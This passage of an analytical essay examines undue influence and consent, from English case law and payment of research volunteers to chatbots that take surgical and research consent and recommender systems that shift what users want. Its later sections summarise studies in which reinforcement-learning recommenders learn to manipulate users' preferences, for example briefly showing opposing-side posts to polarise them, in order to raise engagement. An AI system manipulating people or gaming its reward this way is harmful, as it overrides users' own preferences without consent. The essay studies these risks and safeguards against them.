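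In some relationships, the weaker party does not have to prove that they trusted the stronger one. The law conclusively presumes that parents have influence over their children, solicitors over their clients and doctors over their patients. It presumes that they abused this influence only if the transaction is suspicious. Lord Nicholls remarked that without this requirement, the law would have to treat every child's Christmas present to a parent as the product of undue influence. Marriage is not one of these relationships, and a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for an explanation, since the family may live off the business.

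### What independent advice can do

The other party can try to rebut the inference of undue influence by showing that the person had independent advice. Lord Nicholls warned that this is not conclusive, because someone may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another's influence. A court must ask whether the advice had an "emancipating effect", so that the transaction did not result from undue influence.

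The House of Lords asked less of banks. A bank cannot see what happens between a couple at home, and the judges did not want it to try. They required it to follow a fixed procedure whenever one person guarantees another's debts and their relationship is not commercial. If a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts, the bank writes to her directly, explains why it wants her to have a solicitor and asks her to choose one. It sends the solicitor the financial details, passes on any suspicion that her husband has misled or pressured her, and waits for written confirmation that the solicitor has advised her. The solicitor meets her without her husband, explains in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, and tells her that the decision is hers alone.

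The procedure protects against ignorance better than against pressure. Lord Bingham thought it would virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but would only reduce the risk that he had coerced her. A lower court had wanted the solicitor to make sure the wife was free from improper influence, and to refuse to act for her if she was not. Lord Nicholls rejected this as intrusive, inconclusive and expensive. The solicitor may not veto a bad bargain unless the wife is obviously being grievously wronged. To save money, her husband's solicitor may also advise her, if there is no conflict of interest. The wives' lawyers had told the court that such advice was often a charade, and Lord Nicholls agreed that its quality in some of the cases was disturbing.

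### Undue influence and undue inducement

Researchers who recruit volunteers often have no close relationship with them, but they can offer money. The *Belmont Report* (1979), a US commission's statement of ethical principles for research on people, requires consent to be free of coercion and undue influence. It defines coercion as an overt threat of harm, made intentionally to get someone to comply, and undue influence as an excessive or improper reward, or some other overture, offered for the same purpose. A reward that is ordinarily acceptable can also become undue influence if the person is especially vulnerable.

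This definition of undue influence covers two different problems. One of the commission's examples is manipulating a person's choice through a close relative's controlling influence, which resembles *Re T*. An excessive payment can influence someone without any trust or closeness. Bioethicists often call this undue inducement, meaning an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgement of the risks. Time away from her mother might have helped Miss T, but a volunteer tempted by $5,000 would still be tempted at home, so ethics committees have often limited the payment itself.

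### Two trials of paying volunteers

In 2021 Scott Halpern and colleagues published an experiment on whether money has this effect on people deciding whether to join one of two real studies. One compared ways to help people with depression stop smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly offered each person no money, a smaller sum or a larger one.

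| Study | Payment offered | Agreed to join |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | $0 | 47 of 216 (21.8%) |
| Smoking | $200 | 78 of 217 (35.9%) |
| Smoking | $500 | 104 of 221 (47.1%) |
| Walking | $0 | 98 of 216 (45.4%) |
| Walking | $100 | 102 of 212 (48.1%) |
| Walking | $300 | 92 of 214 (43.0%) |

Money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking study but made no clear difference in the walking study. Payment may simply make a reasonable choice more attractive, so higher enrolment is not evidence of undue inducement. Halpern and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the study's risk on a ten-point scale. People who think a study is risky should be less willing to join it. If money impairs their judgement, perceived risk should affect their willingness less as the payment rises.

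The researchers measured the weakening with a ratio of odds, in which 1 means no change, and decided beforehand that a ratio of 2 or more would count as undue inducement. The upper confidence limits were 1.15 in the smoking study and 0.99 in the walking study, so they concluded that the payments were not undue inducement. Larger payments also had no significant effect on how long people spent on the risk sections of the consent form, how well they understood the study, how risky they thought it was or whether they felt coerced. In a similar test, the researchers found no evidence that money mainly drew in people on low incomes.

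Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, question the threshold of 2. Suppose 40 percent of unpaid people join when they think the risk is low and 25 percent when they think it is high, while 40 percent of paid people join either way. The unpaid group's odds of joining halve, from 40:60 to 25:75, while the paid group's odds stay the same, so the ratio is exactly 2 and the payment counts as undue. If the unpaid figure had fallen only to 26 percent, the payment would not have counted as undue. Ngo and colleagues argue that no experiment can settle where the threshold should be, because that is an ethical question.

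They are right about the principle, but it makes little difference to these results. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 1.15 corresponds to a fall from 40 percent to about 37 percent, so a much stricter threshold would have led to the same conclusion.

Their objection to the definition is more important. Some bioethicists think undue inducement makes people underestimate a study's risk, whereas Halpern and colleagues tested whether money changes how much weight people give to the risk they perceive. If a payment lowered everyone's estimate of the risk, the main test could miss that effect. Halpern and colleagues did find that perceived risk did not change with payment, which is somewhat reassuring. A bigger limitation is that neither study was dangerous and no offer exceeded $500. In *The Hospitalist*, Halpern claimed only to have put to rest concerns about "moderate incentives in low-risk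 trials".

### Whether limits on payment are paternalistic

Some ethicists think that fear of undue inducement harms volunteers more than the money does. In *Paying Research Participants*, Largent and Fernandez Lynch argue that a genuine offer cannot coerce anyone, because it contains no threat. They also think that an offer of payment can seldom be an undue inducement, because an ethics committee must find a study's risks reasonable, without counting the payment as a benefit, before recruitment begins. If it is reasonable for a neighbour to shovel your snow for free, it is still reasonable when you offer her $1,000. On this view, a committee that caps the payment protects competent adults from a reasonable choice and leaves most of them with less money.

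Largent and Fernandez Lynch allow exceptions. A committee approves a study for a whole group, and cannot know that one volunteer is a concert pianist for whom numb fingers would be a disaster. High payments may also tempt people to hide an illness that should exclude them. A committee that advises the US health department (HHS) likewise criticizes a "better safe than sorry" approach to payment. It would worry only when money seems likely to stop people from properly considering and understanding what they are agreeing to.

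Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, reply that this overlooks people who understand the risks. Someone who distrusts the researchers may want to stay out of a study but find the money impossible to refuse. They argue that her participation is then involuntary, however safe the study is. They accept reimbursement and fair pay for a volunteer's time, but would limit any further incentive to about €100 until there is better evidence.

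The dispute is over whether the distrustful volunteer, who everyone agrees understands the study, has lost control of her decision or has reluctantly put the money first. Al and colleagues suggest looking for higher rates of regret and dropout among people who received larger incentives. Those data would be useful, although people also regret free choices that turn out badly. If poverty makes the offer irresistible, a cap on incentives leaves her just as poor and takes away one way of earning money. Al and colleagues answer that nobody is entitled to an incentive, but that does not show she is better off without the offer.

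Newer evidence gives little support to caps on payments. In *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* (Benson, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of Halpern's data, payments were associated with smaller gaps in enrolment between Black and White patients. In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects. Before deciding, most could choose between a video on reasons to eat insects and one on reasons not to. The higher payment raised the share who chose the encouraging video from 81.2 to 88.7 percent.

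Money therefore biased the search for information, as critics of high payments had predicted. To find out whether this harmed anyone, Ambuehl let the students handle the insects after they had decided, then asked for the lowest sum they would accept. By this measure, about a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. An analysis that adjusted for the payment's possible effect on the sums students named found larger losses at $30, but also larger gains. No way of weighing gains against losses favoured allowing the $3 offer and banning the $30 one.

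In a second experiment, 406 people decided whether to risk losing €100 for a payment of €20 to €80, with help from an adviser of their choice. Higher payments made them more likely to choose an adviser who tended to recommend accepting. Ambuehl shows that a perfectly rational person would do the same, because mistakenly refusing a larger payment means giving up more money. Even so, the result raises a concern about the *Etridge* procedure, which lets the wife nominate her own solicitor, because someone who already leans towards "yes" may choose an adviser who will agree with her.

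### Applying the doctrine to a system that advises millions

The presumption based on trust suits an AI adviser well, because a person who relies on a system for medical or financial decisions is in much the same position as a patient or client. She would not have to identify the sentence that changed her mind. The House of Lords also made the bank's duties depend on the type of relationship, so that nobody has to examine each couple's feelings. A rule for millions of users would also have to work without examining each user individually.

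The requirement of a suspicious transaction is harder to apply to AI systems. In the earlier example of an operation, tailored wording would produce 400 extra agreements among 1,000 patients. Yet a court that examined any one agreement would see a patient accepting an operation her hospital had offered, which calls for no explanation. The influence can be detected only by comparing groups of patients who received different wording. The company that runs the system could make that comparison, so a large difference in agreement rates could replace the suspicious transaction as the reason to require an explanation from the company.

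Independent advice could in principle also protect people who consent to an AI system's requests, but the adviser has to be free of the system's influence. A second chatbot built on the same model might share the tendencies that shaped the first one's advice. A human adviser would avoid that problem, but few everyday decisions could justify the expense. The judges in *Etridge* were unwilling to make even a couple mortgaging their home pay for a separate solicitor. Research ethics uses a cheaper protection, a committee that rejects unreasonable studies before anyone asks for consent. The committee's review works however persuasive the recruiter is, but only against requests that would be unreasonable for the whole group.

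Other parts of the doctrine depend on the influencer being human. The judges in *Re T* could infer what the mother had done because they knew what she believed and when she had been alone with her daughter. Daily use of an AI system leaves no such pattern, and the system may have no belief or aim that a court could recognize. The *Belmont Report* defines both coercion and undue influence by the purpose of obtaining compliance, and in *Etridge* undue influence means that someone has misused their influence. A company that profits from each agreement has a visible motive, but it may never have intended the system's wording. Shifting the burden of proof to the company would help, because it would lose if it could not account for the wording.

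## Chatbots that take consent before surgery or research

A case discussed in medical ethics closely resembles the invented example of a system that words its own request for an operation. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) ask whether a hospital could let a chatbot handle most of the conversation with a patient before the patient signs a consent form. The chatbot would run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.

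### What the app takes over from the doctors

Their example is Jane, a mother of three who has discussed contraception with her doctor and wants tubal ligation, an operation that blocks, ties or cuts the fallopian tubes. Normally a junior doctor would briefly go through the risks with her and ask her to sign. Instead, the hospital sends her a link to an app that she can ask questions whenever she likes in the weeks before the operation. Jane and her doctor receive a transcript. On the day of the operation, the doctor confirms the information and her consent in a short conversation.

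The app takes over explaining the procedure, its risks and the alternatives, answering Jane's questions, and recording what she heard. The surgeon still discusses her options and values with her beforehand, handles any concern the app cannot, and confirms her consent at the end. The surgeon must also investigate any doubt about her capacity or whether she is acting freely, but otherwise nobody formally assesses either. Junior doctors seldom do more than ask whether the patient is willing to go ahead, and Allen and colleagues would not require more of the app.

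They also produced a sample conversation, in which Jane admits that she is unsure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The app replies that the decision should be mainly about her, and that she might talk to her partner, her doctor or a counsellor. This is good advice, and the transcript would alert her doctor to the kind of family pressure that the judges in *Re T* could only infer from its timing.

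The sample has weaknesses too. The app described the operation as low-risk, "especially for someone with no past medical history like you", before listing any complications. The list left out pain, which the app mentioned only after Jane complained.

### The case for replacing the junior doctor

Current practice is poor. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 90 percent of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In another study, 57 percent of Irish surgical interns had never had a senior colleague formally explain the procedure to them, and 73.3 percent had never taken consent under supervision. Doctors commonly ask for consent on the morning of the operation, when a patient has little time to think and may find it awkward to refuse.

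An app would give a patient weeks to ask questions. She might also ask it things she would not ask a doctor. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) notes that patients hold back questions they consider trivial because they don't want to waste a doctor's time.

The 2023 paper concludes that wherever a surgeon may delegate the task of taking consent to a junior doctor, it would probably be better to delegate it to a language model. If research confirmed this, doctors might have a duty to use the model. The comparison with current practice is fair, but a hospital could also improve that practice by training its junior doctors and starting the consent conversation earlier.

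Some of the paper's supporting evidence also comes from a different kind of system, a chatbot called Gia that cut the time from referral to completed consent by 11 days. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Augmenting research consent* that Gia followed rules and gave fixed responses. Its success is a reason to put consent online, but it is weak evidence about how a system that composes its own answers would perform.

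### Trust, responsibility and nudging

In 2023, Allen and colleagues left open whether patients would trust such an app. They expected some patients to miss human empathy, but thought consistent information might strengthen trust over time.

Allen and colleagues were firmer about responsibility. They argued that the surgeon should remain responsible for making sure that the consent is valid, and that developers should share liability if a flaw in the system harms someone. A junior doctor must recognize when she needs help and ask a senior colleague, but a language model cannot assess its own abilities in the same way or answer for its mistakes. The surgeon therefore has to review what the app told the patient. They left open how long this would take. Surgeons may save no time if they have to read weeks of conversation, but they may miss the sentence about Jane's partner if they skim it.

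Nudging means steering a choice through the way someone presents it. The 2023 paper has no section on it, but Allen and colleagues discuss it in their 2024 paper, which extends the proposal to clinical trials. They argue that a language model has no reason of its own to pressure anyone, but a drug company might program it to, and it might influence people inadvertently. Their rule of thumb is that the model should be no more or less persuasive than a human researcher, who may already use vivid imagery and emotional language. They concede that it is hard to check whether a model meets this standard.

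It is also a weak limit, because nobody has measured how persuasive human researchers are. Kiener (2021) proposes a stricter test in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, arguing that a nudge undermines consent if and only if it cannot be justified to the patient. A hospital could easily justify to Jane the app's use of plain language, but it would struggle to justify the app choosing a phrase because women like her agree more often when they read it.

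The test matters more as the proposed apps do more. In the original example, Jane had chosen the operation before she opened the app. The app that Allen, Levy and Wilkinson describe would also help patients make vague values precise, and would build a profile of how each patient absorbs information and makes decisions. The profile could help a patient who understands stories better than percentages, but it could also reveal which presentation would make her most likely to agree. The app would now be influencing what she wants as well as what she knows.

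### How the public judges an AI's consent conversation

To test the idea, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, recruited 416 people in the UK, a sample representative for age, ethnicity and gender, and kept the 376 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Everyone read about Robin, who needs gallbladder surgery, and then read the same GPT-4-written transcript of Robin's consent conversation. The researchers told 121 people that the other speaker was Consent-GPT, 131 that it was a junior doctor, and 124 that it was the surgeon.

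Participants then rated whether Robin's consent was valid and whether they would be satisfied with the process. They also rated whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital over a known complication if someone had mentioned it beforehand, and if nobody had. The order of these two questions varied.

| Judgement | Consent-GPT | Junior doctor | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 87.6% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
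| Agreed that the process was satisfactory | 59.5% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| Support for suing if Robin was warned (median, 0–100) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Support for suing if Robin was not warned (median, 0–100) | 81 | 71 | 75 |

Most people accepted the AI's version as valid but liked it much less, although the words were identical. One participant thought the AI had "probably explained it more clearly than a real doctor would". Another thought that a doctor in the room might have read Robin's body language and prompted more questions. People were somewhat more willing to blame the hospital when it had used an AI, but whether anyone had warned Robin affected blame far more.

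The conditions also differed in timing, since the doctors spoke to Robin for ten minutes on the morning of surgery, while the app was available for two weeks. The extra time should have favoured the app, so the study may understate how much people dislike the AI itself.

High ratings for validity do not show that the consent would be valid. Allen and colleagues acknowledge earlier research finding that laypeople care mainly about whether a person is capable of making an autonomous decision, and less about whether her decision is well informed. The design also excluded the kind of influence that a consent constraint must address, because everybody read the same transcript and the AI could not choose different words from the surgeon's to get Robin to agree.

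### Bard's argument for a moratorium

Jennifer Bard, an American law professor, wants to keep persuasive AI out of research recruitment because of that influence. In *AI’s Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, she proposes a ban on using it to obtain consent until researchers know more about how to reduce the threat. She reasons that the purpose of research is to gain information, not to serve the participant's interests. For this reason, US law protects research participants more strongly than patients, and participants cannot waive that protection.

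An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve in advance a study's advertisements and everything the researchers show to potential participants. A board cannot do this for a system that composes its material during the conversation. Bard imagines an avatar with whatever face, voice and turns of phrase a particular person finds most persuasive, which a human recruiter could not lawfully adopt. One person might meet a prominent scientist, another a film star, and a third someone who looks and sounds like herself.

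Sponsors of drug trials also have a strong motive to use such a system, because an approved drug can be very profitable and recruitment is often the main bottleneck. They are under pressure to enrol more Black participants too, and Bard notes that many experts attribute low enrolment to a rational distrust of medicine. A system good at overcoming reluctance would then be used on people who have reason to be reluctant. *Protecting the Promise to the Families of Tuskegee* (Bard, 2023), a longer article named after the US government's notorious syphilis study, makes the case without alleging ill intent by anyone who develops or uses the software.

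Bard cites, as evidence that software can steer choices, a program that trained people over a series of interactions to prefer an option the researchers had picked in advance. Bard dates it to 2022, but the description fits an experiment that Dezfouli (2020) published with Richard Nock and Peter Dayan in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used neural network models of human choice to create artificial opponents that push a person's choices towards a target. The opponents succeeded in three laboratory tasks, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response and dealing with another player.

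The experiment was an early demonstration that a machine can learn to exploit patterns in how people choose. But it predates ChatGPT, and none of its participants were deciding whether to join a trial. The newer persuasion experiments that Bengio and colleagues collect are closer to Bard's concern because they involve conversation, although they measured opinions and beliefs, not consent.

Allen and colleagues have a good reply to the point about advance approval. Boards approve the information sheet and the consent form, but largely leave the conversation to the researcher, and usually nobody records it. Vasilenko (2026), who chairs a review board, writes that generic recruitment advertising often bypasses the boards too. Bard is therefore comparing AI with a stricter system than the one that exists. Still, a human recruiter has one face and a limited range of manners, and can talk to only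 so many people, while an adaptive system could find the best approach for each person among thousands.

### The evidence from patients

Researchers have hardly tested any of this on people facing a real decision. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to July 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, and describe the direct evidence on surgical consent as limited to simulations and document analyses. In one study of consent forms from 15 medical centres, GPT-4 lowered the median reading level from grade 13.9 to 8.9. In a Korean study of forms for liver surgery, a language model made the text shorter and easier to read, but reviewers rated its descriptions of the risks lower.

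The simulations have limits. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent* (Teasdale, Mills and Costello, 2024) had 86 people, some of them medical staff, pretend to be awaiting a tonsillectomy and talk to ChatGPT. Most participants (86 percent) found the information clear, and 57 percent thought the system respected their preferences. The study had no comparison group.

Koliou and colleagues' description is slightly too bleak, because a few trials have involved real patients. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, discuss three randomized ones:

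- In Turkey, patients who put their questions about a heart scan called coronary angiography to a chatbot understood its risks better than those who had the usual talk with a doctor. Satisfaction was similar.
- In Canada, men who used ChatGPT before a vasectomy appointment needed 7.7 minutes with the doctor instead of 10.6, and doctors rated their understanding at 8.8 instead of 6.7.
- In China, patients awaiting a knee replacement were less anxious after a consent process that included ChatGPT, scoring 10.48 on an anxiety scale compared with 12.75.

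These results support the claim that a chatbot can inform people, but none shows whether it changed how many patients agreed. Patients may have been less anxious because they understood the operation or because the chatbot reassured them, and reassurance could make them more likely to agree.

Neither review describes a 2026 trial in which an AI system led the consent conversation with real patients. The closest recent trial, *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026), used no adaptive system. It randomly assigned 1,535 people to a text-only consent process or to one that added a video featuring a physician, a patient or an animation. Consent rates were similar in all four groups. This is some evidence that changing the face has little effect by itself, but everyone in a group saw the same video, and Bard's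 concern is with a face chosen for each viewer.

Koliou and colleagues conclude that AI cannot establish capacity, voluntariness or final authorization. A patient who can correctly explain the operation back to a chatbot may still not be deciding freely, so they leave that assessment to a clinician. Jane's short talk with her doctor would formally meet this requirement, but a few questions on the day would not reveal whether the app's choice of words had swayed her decision.

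### Safeguards short of a ban

Writing every reply in advance is the most direct answer to Bard's legal objection, because a board can then read them all and the system cannot tailor its wording to anyone. The text may still be slanted, like the surgeon's survival rate, but the board can find the slant. A ban on adaptive wording, voices and faces would therefore meet much of the objection and still allow chatbots like Gia.

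This safeguard makes a chatbot less helpful, as a partial version of it shows. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built a research-consent chatbot that bases its answers on approved documents and filters out questions beyond them. It refused 97 percent of 100 questions it should not have answered, while GPT-4 without these controls refused 90 percent. But it answered only 69 percent of 36 legitimate questions, and GPT-4 answered all of them. The chatbot still writes its own sentences, so a board that has approved the documents has not approved the tone. Giorgi and colleagues say that boards have no guidance yet on how to oversee such systems, and they have not tested theirs on research participants.

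Transcripts are an improvement on unrecorded conversations because an auditor could use them to find a false statement or a missing risk, such as the pain that Jane's app left out. They are less useful for detecting wording that is truthful but tailored, which only a comparison between groups would expose. Allen and colleagues suggest that boards audit a random sample, but this would not compare groups. A better check would be to compare refusal rates between AI and human consent-takers, which is among the research priorities in Allen and colleagues' attitude study.

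That comparison can mislead, since an app may enrol more people just because it is easier to reach. Researchers could avoid the problem by giving everyone the same app and randomly assigning them to fixed or adaptive wording. If the adaptive wording raised agreement but not understanding, a board would have good grounds to reject it. If it raised both, the board could not easily tell whether people had agreed because they understood more.

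Another safeguard is to separate whoever informs participants from whoever benefits from their consent, much as a wife guaranteeing her husband's debts sees a solicitor without him. A drug company would then have no say in how the chatbot talks. Allen and colleagues recommend that hospitals run their own models on training data that a review board has approved, which would partly achieve this separation. But a hospital running the trial also needs participants, so an outside body would be safer. Allen and colleagues also suggest studying whether persuasive techniques could improve recruitment, which is the use Bard wants to prevent.

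Separation removes the motive for slanting the conversation, but training could still make the chatbot slanted. Allen and colleagues propose fine-tuning its responses using participants' feedback forms. If people give higher marks to reassuring answers, this training will make the chatbot more reassuring, even if the body that runs it does not care whether anyone enrols.

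## Recommender systems that change what their users want

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person. Unlike a hospital chatbot that asks a patient a question before an operation, it seldom asks a user for anything after she signs up. It records approval signals such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, which its owner takes as evidence that she wants more of the same. If the system's choices change what she wants, they have caused a preference shift that she was given no chance to refuse.

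### How training rewards a change in the user

A simple recommender shows each user whatever she is most likely to click on next. Companies including YouTube and Meta have also worked on training recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to repeat whatever earned a high score. Here the score measures the user's engagement over a long period.

An invented example shows why the longer period matters. Suppose a woman clicks on 3 in 10 gardening posts and 2 in 10 political posts. Once she has seen ten political posts, however, she takes more interest in politics and clicks on 6 in 10 of them. Over 30 posts, the expected totals are

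- gardening only: 30 × 0.3 = 9 clicks
- politics only: 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.6 = 14 clicks

A system that optimizes only for the next click shows her gardening every time. A system trained on total clicks will learn to show her politics, because this loses one click over the first ten posts but gains six over the next twenty. This can happen without any engineer intending it. During training, the system tries many sequences of posts on many users. Some happen to begin with politics, and because those get more clicks, training makes them more frequent. The system only has to learn which sequences get more clicks, so it does not need a separate estimate of her interests.

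*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why a recommender system may get more engagement from users with some preferences than others. More content may be available to satisfy those preferences, and strong preferences may engage users more than mild ones. Users with predictable choices are also easier to satisfy. A system that optimizes only for the next click isn't rewarded for planning to shift preferences, but it can still strengthen a taste by recommending content that matches it.

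### Why terms of service and clicks are weak evidence of consent

A user who accepts a platform's terms of service has consented in the institutional sense that Beauchamp and Faden describe, but she may not have autonomously authorized a shift in her preferences. She agreed to receive recommendations, which is different from agreeing to have her interests changed. The company could hardly have disclosed the change, because it may not know in which direction its system will push her. She can close her account at any time, which makes such blanket consent easier to accept, but the system also influences whether she wants to stay.

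Her later clicks also cannot show that she permitted the change, because in the example she clicks on politics as a result of it. The same problem arises with the imagined anorexia patient who approved of brain stimulation only while the current was on. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still perform well by the usual measures, as long as the user stayed engaged.

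Clicks can also misrepresent what people want at the time. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that its engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

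Milli and colleagues' final version, published in 2025, reports the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 SD small. Compared with the most recent tweets, the ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but wanted the political ones less (0.18 SD). The ranking therefore failed users mainly on politics, where it selected angrier tweets than they said they wanted. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the audit covered only a single moment for each of them.

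A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X users' feeds with their broader values. It surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach their algorithmic feed than posts that agreed with them, because people engage more with what they dispute. Replies can raise a post's score whether they are angry or delighted.

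People may misreport their wishes in surveys or be swayed by the wording of a question. But a user who says she does not want a post and then replies to it has not authorized the platform to send her more like it.

### The 2022 simulation and its penalty

Carroll and colleagues wanted designers to predict preference shifts before releasing a system. They tested the idea on simulated users because researchers can look up a simulated user's true preferences, but never a real user's.

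The simulation represented each user's preferences and each item of content as a vector, or list of numbers. If *u* is the user's preferences and *x* is an item, the user's engagement with the item is the product *u*ᵀ*x*, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. At each step the recommender offered a selection of items, and the user usually chose one that suited her. Her preferences then moved a little towards what she expected the system to offer, because such preferences are more convenient to have. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose preferences. They also made users more predictable in two regions of the space of possible preferences, so that a recommender could gain by moving users there.

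A separate model predicted these shifts without seeing anyone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues trained it on 7,500 records of simulated users, each with ten steps of offers and choices, and tested its predictions on another 2,500. They trained it to estimate a user's current preferences from her history, based on how well those estimates explained her next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had the model predict a choice, added it to the history and repeated the process. The forecasts were almost as accurate as ones made with full knowledge of how the users changed.

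They then judged the predicted shifts against two baselines that they considered fairly safe. One was the user's initial preferences. The other was the preferences she would have developed if she had seen random content, which stood in for having no recommender. For each item she chose, they calculated how much it would have engaged her under each baseline. If engagement dropped sharply, the item appealed to her mainly because the system had changed her preferences.

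The penalty changed an item's score to the equally weighted sum of its engagement under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have had after seeing random content. A system could no longer score well just by shifting her preferences toward ones that produced more engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random content |
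|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system without the penalty got the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe that reduction as slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

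In practice a company would have to train and check its system against predicted users. When Carroll and colleagues did so, the penalty still worked, and the predictions ranked the systems in the right order. But they overestimated the dangerous system's three scores, which added up to 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. An auditor could use such predictions to compare two systems, but not to certify that one is harmless.

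The experiment does not show that real recommenders behave this way, because its designers deliberately built an environment that rewarded changing users' preferences. The method also assumes that designers know roughly how preferences lead to choices. Random content is a questionable stand-in for no influence, since no real person would spend weeks looking at it.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, named the problem "user tampering" and defined it more exactly. They traced a causal path from a recommendation to the user's hidden interests, then to her later clicks, and then to the system's reward. User tampering is learnable if a system can raise its expected reward along this path. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught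 it to recommend if recommendations could not affect preferences. The definition resembles the proposed test of intent that changes how an influence works and checks whether the system adjusts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each of five users, drawing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The users differed in how likely they were to click on posts from each source. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans added one rule, loosely based on research into polarization, that seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts.

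The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested a left-wing user with left-wing and centrist posts. Then it showed her mostly right-wing posts, although she seldom clicked on them. For the second half, it returned to left-wing posts, which she now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on the centrist, because the rule gave it no way to change that user. It also used the strategy on four users who were not in its training.

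A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten posts, then kept to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary for engagement, yet repeated training runs kept producing it. The result is weak evidence about actual platforms, because the simulation had only three sources and five people, and the polarizing rule was built into it. But it does show that a system can manipulate people without being told to.

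Other researchers had suggested rewarding a recommender for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of the user's preferences, so that it would get no extra reward for changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that if the user became interested in politics for her own reasons, the system would still not show her political content.

After these two early simulations, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalized the argument mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They traced the incentive to change users' preferences to scoring each recommendation by the preferences the user has at that moment. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) replaces the penalty for shifting preferences with limits on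 the shift at any one step and on the total shift, both measured against a baseline system. The limits rule out large shifts even when the gain in engagement would outweigh a penalty. Someone must still choose the baseline and the limit on the total shift.

### What happened to people on X

Simulations can establish that recommender systems have an incentive to change their users, but only experiments on real users can measure how much feeds change them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active X users in the United States to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

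Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used X's default algorithmic feed, and 24 percent had chosen the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, comparing users who switched with similar users who kept their original feed.

| Outcome (effects in SD) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
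|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant, while none of the effects of switching it off were. The shifts in opinion were small but not trivial. For example, among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25 percent of those switched to the algorithm thought the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the opposing party.

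The accounts people followed are part of the explanation. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and people who were moved onto it began to follow more conservative activists. They would still have followed those accounts after going back to the chronological feed, where about 60 percent more of the posts would have come from conservative accounts than if they had never left.

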